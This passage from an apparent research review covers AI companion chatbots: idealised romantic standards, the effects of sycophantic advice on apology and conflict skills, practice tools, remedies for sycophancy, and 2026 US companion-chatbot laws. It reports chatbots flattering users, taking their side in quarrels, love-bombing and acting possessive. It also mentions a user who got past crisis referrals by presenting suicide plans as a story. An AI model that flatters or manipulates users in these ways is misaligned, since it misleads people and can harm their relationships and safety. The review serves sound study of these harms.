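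The raised-standard hypothesis is more plausible for romance, because users can design an AI partner in a way that nobody can design a friend. *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, also by Chen and Hiniker, cites a survey of 2,431 US adults aged 18 to 30, in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* notes that research on romantic chatbots is early and observational, with no randomised trials like those of therapy chatbots.

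One of Chen and Hiniker's 16 interviewees, a 22-year-old man who had created a girlfriend on ChatGPT, said the relationship had made him want a human partner who was "a little more obedient". He knew this was unrealistic, but his companion accepted him unconditionally, and he couldn't help wishing that a human partner would too. Another man said he treated the chatbot Grok as the perfect model and compared imperfect human beings with it. A woman whose companion played a multimillionaire with a mansion and a sports car had begun to think that such men might be easy to find.

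Other participants had raised their standards in ways their friends would probably welcome. One woman's ex-boyfriend had never listened to her. When the chatbot did, she decided to look for a man who would. The woman with the multimillionaire also found him possessive, and said she would watch out for possessive men in future. If someone has put up with bad treatment because she thought it was normal, a chatbot that raises her expectations may help her. If she then becomes less satisfied with her relationships, that could even be a good sign, but researchers can't use a seven-point scale to distinguish it from unfair disappointment with a good partner.

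Lai and Cheon (2026), in *Fast-food Intimacy*, found a similar mixture in interviews with 16 people, nearly all women, who used an AI boyfriend on the Chinese social app Soul. One said her AI boyfriend had given her a more idealised picture of a partner, and that if she couldn't find someone like him, "maybe I'd rather not date at all". Some put less effort into dating, and some worried about the relationship's long-term effects on them.

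Soul, however, had written this boyfriend as a "bossy CEO", a stock figure in East Asian romances, and he wasn't obedient. When one woman tried to stop him, he replied, "You're my woman." He used pet names almost from the first message, which many of the women thought far too soon. He forgot their names, and they discovered from posts on the app that he was telling other women the same sweet things. One asked why a CEO needed her to pay for his companionship. The women were judging him by human standards, which he often failed to meet, and over time several lowered their expectations and came to treat him as entertainment or "just a tool".

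Women can also use an AI partner to question what men expect of them. *He is my savior, my guiding light in the dark* analyses posts by Chinese women on the forum Douban and finds them rethinking the roles of men and women in relationships. About 10% of the users stressed that the conversations were private and under their control, which let them experiment with romance away from the stigma of being single and pressure to have children.

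All this evidence comes from people who chose an AI partner and were willing to talk or write about it. Chen and Hiniker recruited through Reddit, Discord and similar places, and approached people who had already described their AI relationships in public. Interviews can show that some users connect their new standards to a chatbot, but not how many do, or whether the man who wanted an obedient girlfriend had always wanted one and built the chatbot to match. None of these studies followed users into later human relationships to see whether they treated a partner differently.

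There is even less evidence about sex. Smith and colleagues point out that a companion that never judges lets people explore sexual identities and fantasies they might hide from a human partner. They cite an analysis of 227 Replika forum threads, about 11% of which included someone who discussed using the chatbot for interactions outside heterosexual norms. Such use could be valuable to someone who isn't ready to come out. But they also warn that relationships with undemanding companions may reinforce undesirable behaviour. Someone who has learned about sex mainly from a chatbot that agrees to everything may be badly prepared for a partner who says no. That worry is plausible, but forum threads about fantasies can't show what people go on to expect from human partners.

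People are also starting to expect their partners not to discuss the relationship with a chatbot. The Next Web reports that Lindsey Hall, a writer in Texas, discovered that her boyfriend had been complaining about her to ChatGPT and had told it he wasn't proud of her. She said it felt as if she were dating both him and a robot. In a survey of 3,500 users of the dating app Hily, 70% of Generation Z respondents said they wouldn't date someone who relied on AI to make sense of their feelings.

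## Conflict, apology and social skills

People learn to handle conflict mostly by quarrelling and making up. A woman who hangs up on her sister, for example, will have to ring back sooner or later. She will then need to work out how the first call sounded to her sister, listen to criticism she thinks is unfair, and apologise in a way her sister can believe. They may also have to agree on who is having their mother at Christmas. Some critics worry that people who take their quarrels to a chatbot will get worse at these skills or never learn them.

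### What a quarrel teaches

People improve these skills through feedback from someone who cares how things turn out. Suppose the woman assumes that her sister snapped because she was tired, until her sister tells her it was because of a remark about her children. The woman says she is sorry, but that her sister started it. Her sister goes quiet, and the woman learns that an apology with a "but" in it may not count as one. She also gets some practice in tolerating disagreement, because she has to stay on the line through the uncomfortable silence.

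A chatbot can explain how to apologise if a user asks. Because a clumsy apology can't hurt a chatbot, the user can also practise on it without losing anything, but this removes much of the reason to get better.

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues for the value of friction between people in *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in *Science*. People are not perfectly attuned to one another, and she believes that relationships deepen and moral understanding develops through the resulting friction (Miami Herald, 2026). In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, she says that friction feels bad "but we learn from it". She argues that the more distorted the feedback people get, the less they know how to navigate the real social world.

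The argument is older than today's chatbots. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, argued in *Reclaiming Conversation* (2015) that people develop empathy by talking face to face, including through silences and boring stretches, and that phones let them avoid these conversations. Critics quoted by Smith and colleagues similarly complain that companion chatbots offer "the pleasures of companionship without the demands of friendship". The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), compares moral skills to the skills machinists lost when factories automated their work. She argues that people who stop practising moral skills can lose them too, but thinks technology could also strengthen them.

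Chatbots can deskill people in this way only if they replace conversations in which people would have practised. The evidence that they do is mixed. People who gave up AI for two weeks had slightly more contact with others, but three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot didn't reduce the time people spent socialising. Time may be the wrong measure, though, because the woman could see her friend as often as before but stop bringing her the quarrels.

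The argument also assumes that friends push back, and many don't. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University argued in a letter to *Science*, summarised by Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, that people are likely to behave sycophantically too. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that people close to the advice-seeker may answer differently from strangers. They say it is an open question whether friends would differ from chatbots more or less than strangers do. If the woman's friend always takes her side, she loses little practice by talking to a chatbot instead. The sister is harder to replace, since she is the one person sure to have a different account of the phone call.

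Smith and colleagues discuss the "disembodied disconnect hypothesis", which holds that digital contact can make lonely or socially anxious people more anxious and less socially skilled by reducing the little time they spend with others in person. If this is right, companion chatbots would be most likely to harm the people most likely to want them. Smith and colleagues expect better results when someone uses a chatbot alongside contact with other people, for instance to practise a skill or get quick support.

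They also worry about what people practise with chatbots, and cite a study of how men train their Replika companions, in which dominance and control were common themes in forum comments. People can't practise negotiating with a partner who always gives way, and they may get used to expecting others to give way too. However, the comments can't show whether these men behave any differently with women they know.

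### Has anyone measured a loss?

The long-term loss of social skill is still a prediction. In July 2025, Smith and colleagues wrote that it "remains to be documented" whether relationships with chatbots can cause social skills to decay. The longer studies described above don't settle the question because they measured other things, such as loneliness, well-being and time spent with others. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest by measuring intellectual humility. None of these studies tested how well people handled a disagreement at both the start and the end.

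Self-ratings wouldn't be enough to show whether chatbot use changes people's social skills, because someone whose chatbot keeps telling her how thoughtfully she deals with her sister may well come to agree. Researchers would get better evidence by watching people discuss a real disagreement with a partner or relative, both before they start using a chatbot for personal advice and a year or two later, and by asking the partner or relative how it went.

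Adults may be fairly resistant to losing their social skills, since a few months of talking to a chatbot may not undo decades of practice at handling quarrels. Myra Cheng, who led the best-known experiments on sycophantic advice, has said she worries that such advice will make people's social skills worse (Stanford University, 2026). Her experiments measured a more immediate effect, on what people want to do about a quarrel just after a chatbot has taken their side.

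### Three experiments on taking the user's side

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 US adults. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, about things like household chores or trouble with extended family. The researchers chose quarrels where the forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. Some participants read GPT-4o's affirming reply. The others read a reply in the same style that argued, as the forum had, that they were in the wrong.

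In the third experiment, people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The model had hidden instructions to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as none of those things. To check whether the affirming version was realistic, the researchers gave the same conversations to ordinary commercial models, including GPT-5, which endorsed users' actions about as often as the affirming version did.

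Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been. They also rated three statements: that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The table shows how people who got the affirming version differed from those who got the critical one.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Readiness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
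| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about the person's own quarrel | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The percentages are harder to interpret than the points because they depend on how the scale is numbered. A 25% rise of 1.04 points implies that people rated themselves at about 4.2 in the critical group and 5.2 in the affirming group, on a scale that starts at 1. If the same answers were numbered from 0 to 6, the same rise would be about 33%. Judging by the confidence intervals, the live-chat differences are roughly 0.6 standard deviations for feeling in the right, a medium effect, and 0.25 for making amends, a small one.

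Readiness to make amends fell in the live chats from about 4.9 to about 4.4, still above the middle of the scale. Even after eight turns with a chatbot that defended everything they had done, people on average leaned slightly towards putting things right.

Effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, probably because participants knew only what was in a short text and the reply. Someone thinking about her own sister has years of other evidence, so the live chats are the better guide to real life. For those chats, Cheng and colleagues deliberately picked low-stakes situations in which either side might have a case, such as a partner being upset that the participant had gone to an ex's art show without mentioning it. They turned away 881 of 1,713 recruits for having no quarrel close enough to any of the examples. Using situations like these was kinder to participants than making them relive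 something terrible, but nobody had established that the people in the live chats were in the wrong, so some of those who became less willing to apologise may not have owed anyone an apology.

### Warm words and AI labels

The two experiments with imagined quarrels also tested whether the effect depends on a reply's tone or apparent source. A warm, chatty style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how ready they were to make amends. This helps in interpreting Kirk and colleagues' trial, where the steering vector made a model both warmer and more sycophantic. The verdict seems to matter much more than the tone, at least for a single reply about somebody else's quarrel.

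In the other test, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though an AI had written all of them. People who believed the reply was human trusted it more and thought it was better. The largest difference, about a point, was in how moral and sincere they found its source. But the AI label didn't significantly weaken the effect of an affirming reply.

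Distrusting the source therefore seems to give little protection. According to Stanford University, Cheng's co-author Dan Jurafsky says users already know that chatbots flatter people. The woman may know it too and still feel better about having hung up. But the experiment wasn't precise enough to show that a label has no effect. With about 200 people in each of its four groups, it could easily have failed to detect a label that reduced the effect on people's sense of being right by a quarter.

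People who considered the adviser more objective were more strongly affected. But the researchers measured perceived objectivity after participants had read the reply, and anyone it had persuaded had a reason to call the adviser objective. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues found that 7% of people who talked to a chatbot instructed to take their side mentioned its objectivity or fairness in their written comments, compared with 8% of those whose chatbot was instructed to criticise them.

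Across the experiments, participants also rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chats, they were more inclined to return to the affirming version with similar questions.

### Letters of apology

The result that sounds most like behaviour comes from letters that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of the critical group apologised or admitted fault in these letters, compared with 50% of the affirming group.

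The sentence that gives these figures doesn't name the experiment, but the letters were almost certainly written to made-up characters in the imagined quarrels. Participants in those experiments had to write a message to the other character, while people in the live chats wrote only about their impression of the AI.

The task may have widened the gap. Cheng and colleagues report that participants were instructed to write at least two sentences "explaining why you are in the right or in the wrong". They had just read an AI's answer to that question, and some may have copied it. Even so, half of those who had read that they were in the right apologised or admitted some fault.

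The difference may be partly due to what the chatbot leaves out. In the live chats, the affirming version mentioned the other person less often, and fewer than 10% of its messages suggested considering that person's point of view. The critical version made that suggestion much more often. This is roughly what one would expect, since it is hard to criticise how someone treated another person without mentioning that person. The difference in messages doesn't show that users of the affirming version thought less about the other person.

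### Compared with what?

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether discussing a conflict with a sycophantic AI turns people against the other person involved. They describe this additional experiment, which had 1,099 participants, in a footnote to their study of sycophancy and friendship. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person more than those who used a neutral AI did, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

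Cheng and Cinoo Lee worked on both projects, so this isn't a dispute between rival camps. The likeliest reason for the different results is the comparison. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that said "you were right" with one that said "you were wrong". That difference has two parts:

affirming − critical = (affirming − neutral) + (neutral − critical)

In the live chats, readiness to make amends was 4.4 after talking to the affirming chatbot and 4.9 after the critical one. Without a neutral chatbot for comparison, the experiment can't show how much of that gap came from each. If people would have scored 4.8 after talking to a neutral chatbot, affirmation would have lowered their readiness by 0.4 and criticism would have raised it by only 0.1. If they would have scored 4.5, affirmation would have lowered it by only 0.1 and criticism would have raised it by 0.4. Ibrahim and colleagues'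 experiment compared only affirming and neutral chatbots, and it found no difference on either of its two outcomes.

The three-week study found a similar pattern in how certain people felt of their views. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI felt more certain than those who talked to the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those who talked to the neutral one.

Other explanations are possible. The studies measured different outcomes, and the woman could feel entirely justified in hanging up without blaming her sister any more than before. Participants may also have read the neutral replies as approval, as Cheng and colleagues found people often do. If that happened in the experiment with 1,099 people, both groups felt that the AI was on their side, and comparing them would miss the effect. This is less likely because Ibrahim and colleagues removed validating phrases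 from the neutral replies.

The experiment was probably large enough to detect effects the size of those in the live chats. If it had two equal groups, it would usually have detected a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, which is smaller than either live-chat effect. But the footnote gives no effect sizes, so readers can't tell how small an effect the results rule out.

The right comparison depends on what the user would have done otherwise. If the woman would have rung a friend who thinks she behaved badly, the affirming chatbot should be compared with a critical one, and it has probably made an apology less likely. If she would have talked to nobody, it should be compared with no conversation, which neither experiment included. A study with all four conditions, using the same quarrels and questions, would settle most of this.

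Sycophantic AI could also affect how people behave without changing what they think of each other. In their three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic AI gave less prosocial and more user-focused advice than the other versions, and that people were more inclined to follow its advice. For example, a woman might think no worse of her sister and still take a chatbot's suggestion to wait for her sister to ring first.

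All these quarrel experiments took place in a single sitting. Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer someone interacts with a model, and that she thinks the effect compounds over time. If it does, even a small drop in willingness to apologise could affect people's skill at it, because those who apologise less often get less practice.

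### Practising on a chatbot

Encouragingly, Cheng and colleagues also found that people were more willing to make amends after eight turns with a critical chatbot than after eight with a flattering one, so a chatbot can apparently increase that willingness as well as reduce it. Some researchers have built chatbots for people to practise social skills with.

*Rehearsal* (Shaikh et al., 2024) describes a system in which the user argues with a simulated person, such as a difficult colleague. The system draws on a theory of conflict that separates three approaches: discussing what each side needs, insisting on who is entitled to what, and making threats. It gives feedback on the user's approach, suggests others, and lets the user go back and see how the argument would have gone with them, which isn't possible in an argument with a real person.

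To test it, the researchers had 40 people either train with the system or study lecture material on the same theory. Each participant then had a conflict, without any help, with a person working for the researchers. Those who had trained with the system used competitive strategies 67% less than the lecture group and cooperative ones about twice as much. The skill therefore carried over from a simulated opponent to a human one, at least straight after training. But the conflict was staged, the sample was small, and the test measured the same strategies that the system teaches. It doesn't show whether the benefit lasted or extended to real arguments, such as those with family.

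Autistic people who find conversation difficult may have more to gain, since training with a professional is expensive and often hard to get. Koegel and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot called Noora in a small randomised trial with autistic people aged 11 to 35 who had trouble responding empathetically. Noora presents a statement that calls for sympathy or congratulation, the user replies, and Noora gives feedback. Participants were asked to answer ten statements a day, five days a week, for four weeks. Their empathetic responses in ordinary conversations, recorded before and after the training, improved significantly more than those of a group still waiting to use the program.

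This is better evidence of carry-over than a score on the program's own exercises. A waiting list is a weak comparison, though, because the other group had no activity, and some of the benefit may have come from regular practice of any kind. Giving a suitable reply to bad news is also only one part of a conversation. Future studies should test whether participants' conversation partners notice a difference, and whether anyone makes or keeps a friend because of it.

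Smith and colleagues' evidence on socially anxious people comes mainly from users' own accounts. They regard chatbots as suitable for practising social skills because they are always available and don't judge. One user, describing doing things they had once been afraid to do, said, "I blossomed after I met my Replika". The chatbot may have helped that user, but socially anxious people fear being judged by others, and practising with a partner that can't judge them leaves out the hardest part. Such practice could help someone work up to a difficult phone call or make it easier to keep avoiding it, and the effect could differ from week to week even for the same user.

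Chatbots can play a realistic opponent. Smith and colleagues cite research in which ChatGPT's behaviour in bargaining and trust games was statistically indistinguishable from that of human players. Companies that make ordinary companion apps have little reason to use this ability, since customers don't usually pay for a companion that refuses to give in. A practice partner that gives in after one half-hearted apology could do harm by teaching the user that half-hearted apologies work. The practice tools Rehearsal and Noora give users feedback on what they have said, which an agreeable companion mostly doesn't do.

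### Teenagers

Relying on chatbots might cause adults to lose some social skills and keep teenagers from ever acquiring them. Namvarpour and colleagues point out that adolescents are still developing ways to handle frustration and conflict while their friendships are changing and they are becoming more independent of their parents. A companion that never objects could make it easier for them to avoid disagreement and shared responsibility, but it could also let a shy 14-year-old rehearse a difficult conversation. According to the Miami Herald, Perry thinks young people and socially isolated people are among those most at risk.

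Surveys show that a minority of teenagers use chatbots in ways that could affect these skills. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2025 Common Sense Media survey in which nearly a third of US teenagers reported having serious conversations with an AI instead of with people. Ibrahim and colleagues, drawing partly on a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, report that 12% turn to chatbots for personal support. As with adults, the difference may be mostly due to how the questions were worded.

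In the Common Sense Media survey, 39% of teenagers who used AI companions said they had applied in real life social skills they had practised with a companion, such as how to start a conversation. This suggests that many young users see some benefit, but the survey didn't test whether their skills had improved. A teenager who practised an opening line on a chatbot might have managed just as well without it.

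Namvarpour and colleagues sorted quotations from Reddit posts by probable teenagers into 53 topics. Some users described rehearsing relationships with a companion or exploring who they were. Others described a companion replacing people or disrupting their schoolwork and social lives. The quotations can't show which is more common, partly because the researchers instructed the model that selected them to prioritise subjects such as dependence, distress and the replacement of human support.

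The experiments on quarrels and apologies provide little evidence about teenagers, since their participants were adults, with an average age of 38 in Cheng and colleagues' study. A chatbot that takes their side might sway teenagers more easily because they have less experience to judge it against. But it might also affect them less, because at school they are among other people all day and can hardly avoid friction. The Noora trial did include adolescents, but it tested a training program, not a companion.

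Finding out whether relying on chatbots weakens children's social skills would take several years. Researchers could follow a large group of 12-year-olds, record which of them come to rely on chatbots for personal matters, and regularly observe how all the children settle disagreements with friends and parents. They would need to measure social skills and anxiety at the outset, because children who already find other people difficult may be the first to prefer a chatbot. Without that first measurement, a 16-year-old who can't apologise and talks to a chatbot every night would seem to have been harmed by it, even if she had been just as bad at apologising at 12.

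## Which of these features can be changed

A company can easily turn off the notes its chatbot keeps about a user's family, or close the app at midnight. Making the model less ready to take the user's side requires retraining it, with uncertain results. The company cannot make the chatbot lose sleep by staying up to talk, as a friend would.

| Feature | What a company can do | What stays the same |
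|---|---|---|
| Memory | Switch it off, or store both sides of each conversation | The chatbot still adapts to the current conversation |
| Availability | Set time limits, suggest breaks, exclude children | Users can open another chatbot |
| A manner that seeks a bond | Train or steer the model to be more reserved | Some people bond with a reserved chatbot too |
| Agreement | Train the model to disagree, or reword what it reads | It still hears only one side of a quarrel |
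| No needs of its own | Make it act as if it had some | It still has none |

Switching off a chatbot's memory is one of the easiest changes, but it may achieve little. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health.

### Tracing a trait to its causes

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) links each potentially harmful trait to its causes and to the harm it might do. It uses the same eight causes throughout: the digital nature of companions, training text that contains the trait, training towards the wrong goal (such as long conversations), commercial incentives, short product cycles, the lack of settled norms for relationships with AI, attempts to make a character believable, and giving users whatever they want at the moment.

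There are several possible reasons why a companion chatbot might act sulky when its user goes out with friends. Its company may have trained it to prolong conversations, its training text probably included many portrayals of jealous lovers, and some users choose a possessive character on purpose. If the company stops rewarding long conversations, the other two causes remain, so the chatbot may still act sulky.

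Knox and colleagues describe four traits in detail and fourteen more briefly. They drew the traits from real incidents, experts' discussions and science fiction, and they call most of the causal links speculative. Their framework can therefore be used to decide where to look for a remedy, but not to predict whether the remedy will work.

Their definition counts users as harmed if they are worse off than they would be without the companion, or worse off than they would be with a more responsibly designed one. Suppose a lonely man feels better with a companion that acts jealous than he did alone, but has stopped seeing his brother to avoid upsetting it. He counts as harmed if a companion that didn't act jealous would have left him better off. On this view, a company can't defend its design just by showing that its users are happier than they would be without a companion.

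### Training and rewording

Training on people's preferences helps to make chatbots agreeable, and other training can make them less so. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), an early attempt, used simple artificial examples. It tested whether models would reject wrong sums that a user endorsed, but not whether they would still accept correct ones, partly because small models couldn't reliably recognise a correct sum. A companion that had learned only to contradict the woman would be no more use to her than one that always agreed. The improvement in Anthropic's newer model on relationship questions is more encouraging.

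An easier remedy is to change the model's input. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) started with 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements that asserted or denied the claim with varying certainty, and gave all 440 questions and statements to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two models graded the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Replies were also more sycophantic when the user sounded more certain.

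The researchers then had the models restate each claim as a question before answering. They report the effects on a log-odds scale, where lower numbers mean less sycophancy. The value was 1.13 with no remedy and 0.51 when they told the model not to be sycophantic, so that instruction divided the odds of exceeding any given sycophancy score by e^(1.13 − 0.51), or about 1.9.

| Remedy | Value on the log-odds scale | Odds of a higher sycophancy score divided by |
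|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13 | – |
| Telling the model not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 1.9 |
| The model restates the claim as a question, then answers | 0.16 | 2.6 |
| A separate model restates it and passes on only the question | −0.55 | 5.4 |

The last version probably works best because the model that answers never sees how sure the user was.

Under this remedy, if the woman writes that she is convinced she was right to hang up, the software turns this into something like "Was hanging up right?" and the model answers that without asking her anything. The model was also instructed to leave out pronouns, which suits a claim about couples in general better than a quarrel where it matters who said what. Dubois and colleagues warn that rewording could subtly change what users meant, and that less sycophantic replies may seem less empathetic. They tested single replies to invented messages, so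 they can't say whether the benefit would last through a long argument with someone who keeps insisting.

The woman can do this herself without waiting for a company to adopt it. Instead of telling the chatbot that hanging up was fair, she can ask whether it was. A chatbot that asked for her sister's side before giving a view might help more, but this experiment didn't test one.

### Cooler chatbots, breaks and other people

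Kirk and colleagues' trial is a good test of making chatbots less relationship-seeking. Based on its results, this change might slightly reduce the number of users with signs of dependency, but not make users healthier or happier.

Break reminders are messages that suggest the user pause during a long session. Several US laws set the interval at three hours, which few people are likely to reach. Even someone who talks to a companion for three hours a day may spread that time over several conversations.

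A fixed daily limit would affect more people. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment in which limiting social media to 30 minutes a day for three weeks reduced loneliness and depression. But someone whose only confidant is a chatbot would lose more from a daily limit than someone who uses social media to look at photographs.

Chatbots can also encourage users to spend time with other people. Knox and colleagues recommend that companions react warmly when users mention friends, with lines such as "Enjoy your time with friends!" The experiment with the chatbot Jessie offers some support because people left the conversation soonest after a friendly goodbye, but it doesn't show that they went on to see anyone. ChatGPT already gave some reminders of this kind in Fang and colleagues' trial, but the researchers didn't vary them, so the trial can't show whether they helped.

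Such prompts could also hurt. "Have you talked to a friend about this?" is good advice for the woman, because she has one.

### Pretending to have needs

Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion could come to prefer long periods offline, or that its story could end. Some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left, which gave children a happier ending than the death of a neglected pet. A companion could also refuse to talk for a while after a user abuses it.

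They also advise against making companions express vulnerability, fear or suffering, because people then feel responsible for a program. They quote a Replika user who wondered what would happen to the companion if the user could no longer talk to it, and found the thought so upsetting that they had avoided it for about a day.

The two pieces of advice are partly compatible. A companion could go offline until morning without claiming to be tired. The woman would get some practice at waiting, which may be useful, but she still wouldn't be giving up anything for the chatbot's sake. Symons and Sanwoolu's objection to artificial scarcity also applies.

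Ghosh, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, question the conversational form. A search engine lists sources for people to compare, while a chatbot usually gives one answer that sounds complete. They would like more tools built for particular tasks. A tool for family quarrels might show the woman three ways her sister could have heard the phone call. She probably wouldn't mistake it for a friend, but it also wouldn't comfort her much at midnight.

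### Why a company might leave agreement alone

A company that makes its chatbot less agreeable risks losing customers to one that doesn't. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people rated the sycophantic AI as more helpful, and 54.6% preferred it after trying all three versions. The researchers conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough, and that companies will mostly have to change the models themselves. They also want future studies to test warnings and prompts for reflection.

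Whether a menu of chatbot styles helps depends on the default. If users choose as the participants did, adding a menu to a chatbot that agrees with everyone would move 45.4% of them to a version that doesn't take their side. Adding one to a neutral chatbot would move 54.6% to the sycophantic version. Many people would probably never open the settings, so the default matters more than the menu.

The commercial case for agreement may be weaker than it first appears, since much of a warm chatbot's extra appeal faded within a month in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Companies also face consequences for their mistakes. OpenAI had to withdraw its GPT-4o update within days, and Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight US states sued the company in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

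The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to prevent the gravest harms but little reason to curb chatbots' everyday agreement with users. Knox and colleagues explain that US courts mostly rejected similar claims against makers of video games and fast food, although some recent claims that a company failed to warn its users have got further. People who have suffered only emotional harm face a particularly high bar. They have to show that the company knowingly ignored an obvious risk of severe harm and acted in a way that a civilised community would find intolerable. A woman who is 0.2 standard deviations less satisfied with her friends could not meet that standard.

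### What companies say they do

Most of the companies' announced changes deal with children and crises. According to Knox and colleagues, lawsuits and bad publicity in 2025 led Character.AI to announce a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, and OpenAI to plan age checks and parental controls. OpenAI also supported a California law that limits how long minors can use chatbots, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

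Anthropic has published figures on agreement in everyday use of Claude. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's criteria, which include whether Claude keeps its position when challenged and whether its praise is proportional to an idea's merit. A chatbot that changed its mind about the sister only because the woman was annoyed would do badly on the first of these.

Knox and colleagues also cite a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission that accuses Replika of "love bombing", or overwhelming new users with declarations of love.

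### What the laws require

US states introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). By 1 September, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Those in California, New York and Hawaii were already in force, and the others take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, and to have a procedure for directing people to help if they mention suicide or self-harm. California and New York have since added stricter laws for minors.

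| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Some of its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Tell users the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled; remind known minors of this every three hours and suggest a break |
| New York's first law | In force | Tell users it is an AI; have a crisis procedure |
| Oregon SB 1546 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Similar reminders, also for users the company has reason to believe are minors |
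| Washington HB 2225 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Tell everyone at the start and every three hours, and minors every hour; prevent the chatbot from claiming to be human |
| California SB 1119 | Signed on 10 September 2026 | Time limits for minors; alerts to parents about threats of self-harm; safety plans |
| New York S. 9051-B | In force from 1 January 2027 | Avoid twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature with minors |

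The laws cover different products. According to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), California's SB 243 applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which may include general-purpose assistants. Oregon's narrower law applies to products designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal conversation. Users can sue under the California, Oregon and Washington laws, and Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) puts Oregon's damages at $1,000 per violation.

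Most people already know that a chatbot isn't human, so telling them corrects few misunderstandings. The woman knows what she is talking to, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments an AI label didn't significantly weaken the effect of an affirming reply. Crisis procedures address a more serious danger but can also fail. Knox and colleagues mention a user who got round a chatbot's referrals to suicide prevention services by presenting his plans as a story.

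California's SB 1119 goes further by limiting the time minors can spend with chatbots. Lecher reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after getting tips from ChatGPT. It could make companies liable for failing to act on threats of self-harm. Levy adds that legislation signed in California the same month requires developers to assess a model's risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

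New York's second law deals with several of the structural features directly. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, identifies the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October. The text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), prohibits companies from offering minors a chatbot that does any of the following, among other things:

- flatters them or is sycophantic
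- suggests that it is human or has human emotions, or implies a personal relationship with them
- gives personal opinions or makes emotional appeals
- asks unprompted questions about their emotions that go beyond a direct response
- uses personal information that they gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session
- encourages them to keep the conversations secret or to isolate themselves

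The restrictions also apply to adults until the company has checked their age, and a user's own claim to be an adult isn't enough. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

These rules will be hard to apply. Gluck told Levy that some categories are broadly worded or undefined, which makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The law doesn't define flattery, for example. If a chatbot tells a 15-year-old that it was brave of her to apologise to a friend, a court might have to decide whether the praise was excessive.

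The memory rule could backfire. If a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he has stopped eating, a plain reading of the law bars the chatbot from using that information on Tuesday, because the text makes no exception for safety. The law could also distress teenagers who are already attached to a companion that remembers them. Researchers could learn a lot by surveying New York teenagers before and after 1 January, alongside teenagers in a neighbouring state without such a law.

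In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier draft of the bill covered homework tools and coding assistants, even though they don't pose the dangers of a companion. The signed text still covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and adapts its replies over time. It exempts systems that businesses use internally, but exempts customer service and research tools only if they can't respond on other topics.

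Outside the US states, fewer laws deal specifically with companions. Levy describes Congress as doing little to regulate AI, and President Trump has warned states against regulating it. Knox and colleagues find it uncertain how the European Union's 2024 AI Act classifies companions. It might treat them as high-risk systems that recognise emotions, or as general-purpose AI, which faces fewer restrictions.

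### Reasons to leave chatbots alone

Adults are entitled to company that other people think is bad for them. Nobody requires the woman's friends to challenge her, and she may know that her chatbot flatters her and like it anyway. Knox and colleagues distinguish between what people want now and what they want to want, as with a smoker who wants a cigarette but also wants to quit. That distinction is a good reason to help users who say they want to cut down, but a much weaker reason for a company to overrule someone who has no such wish.

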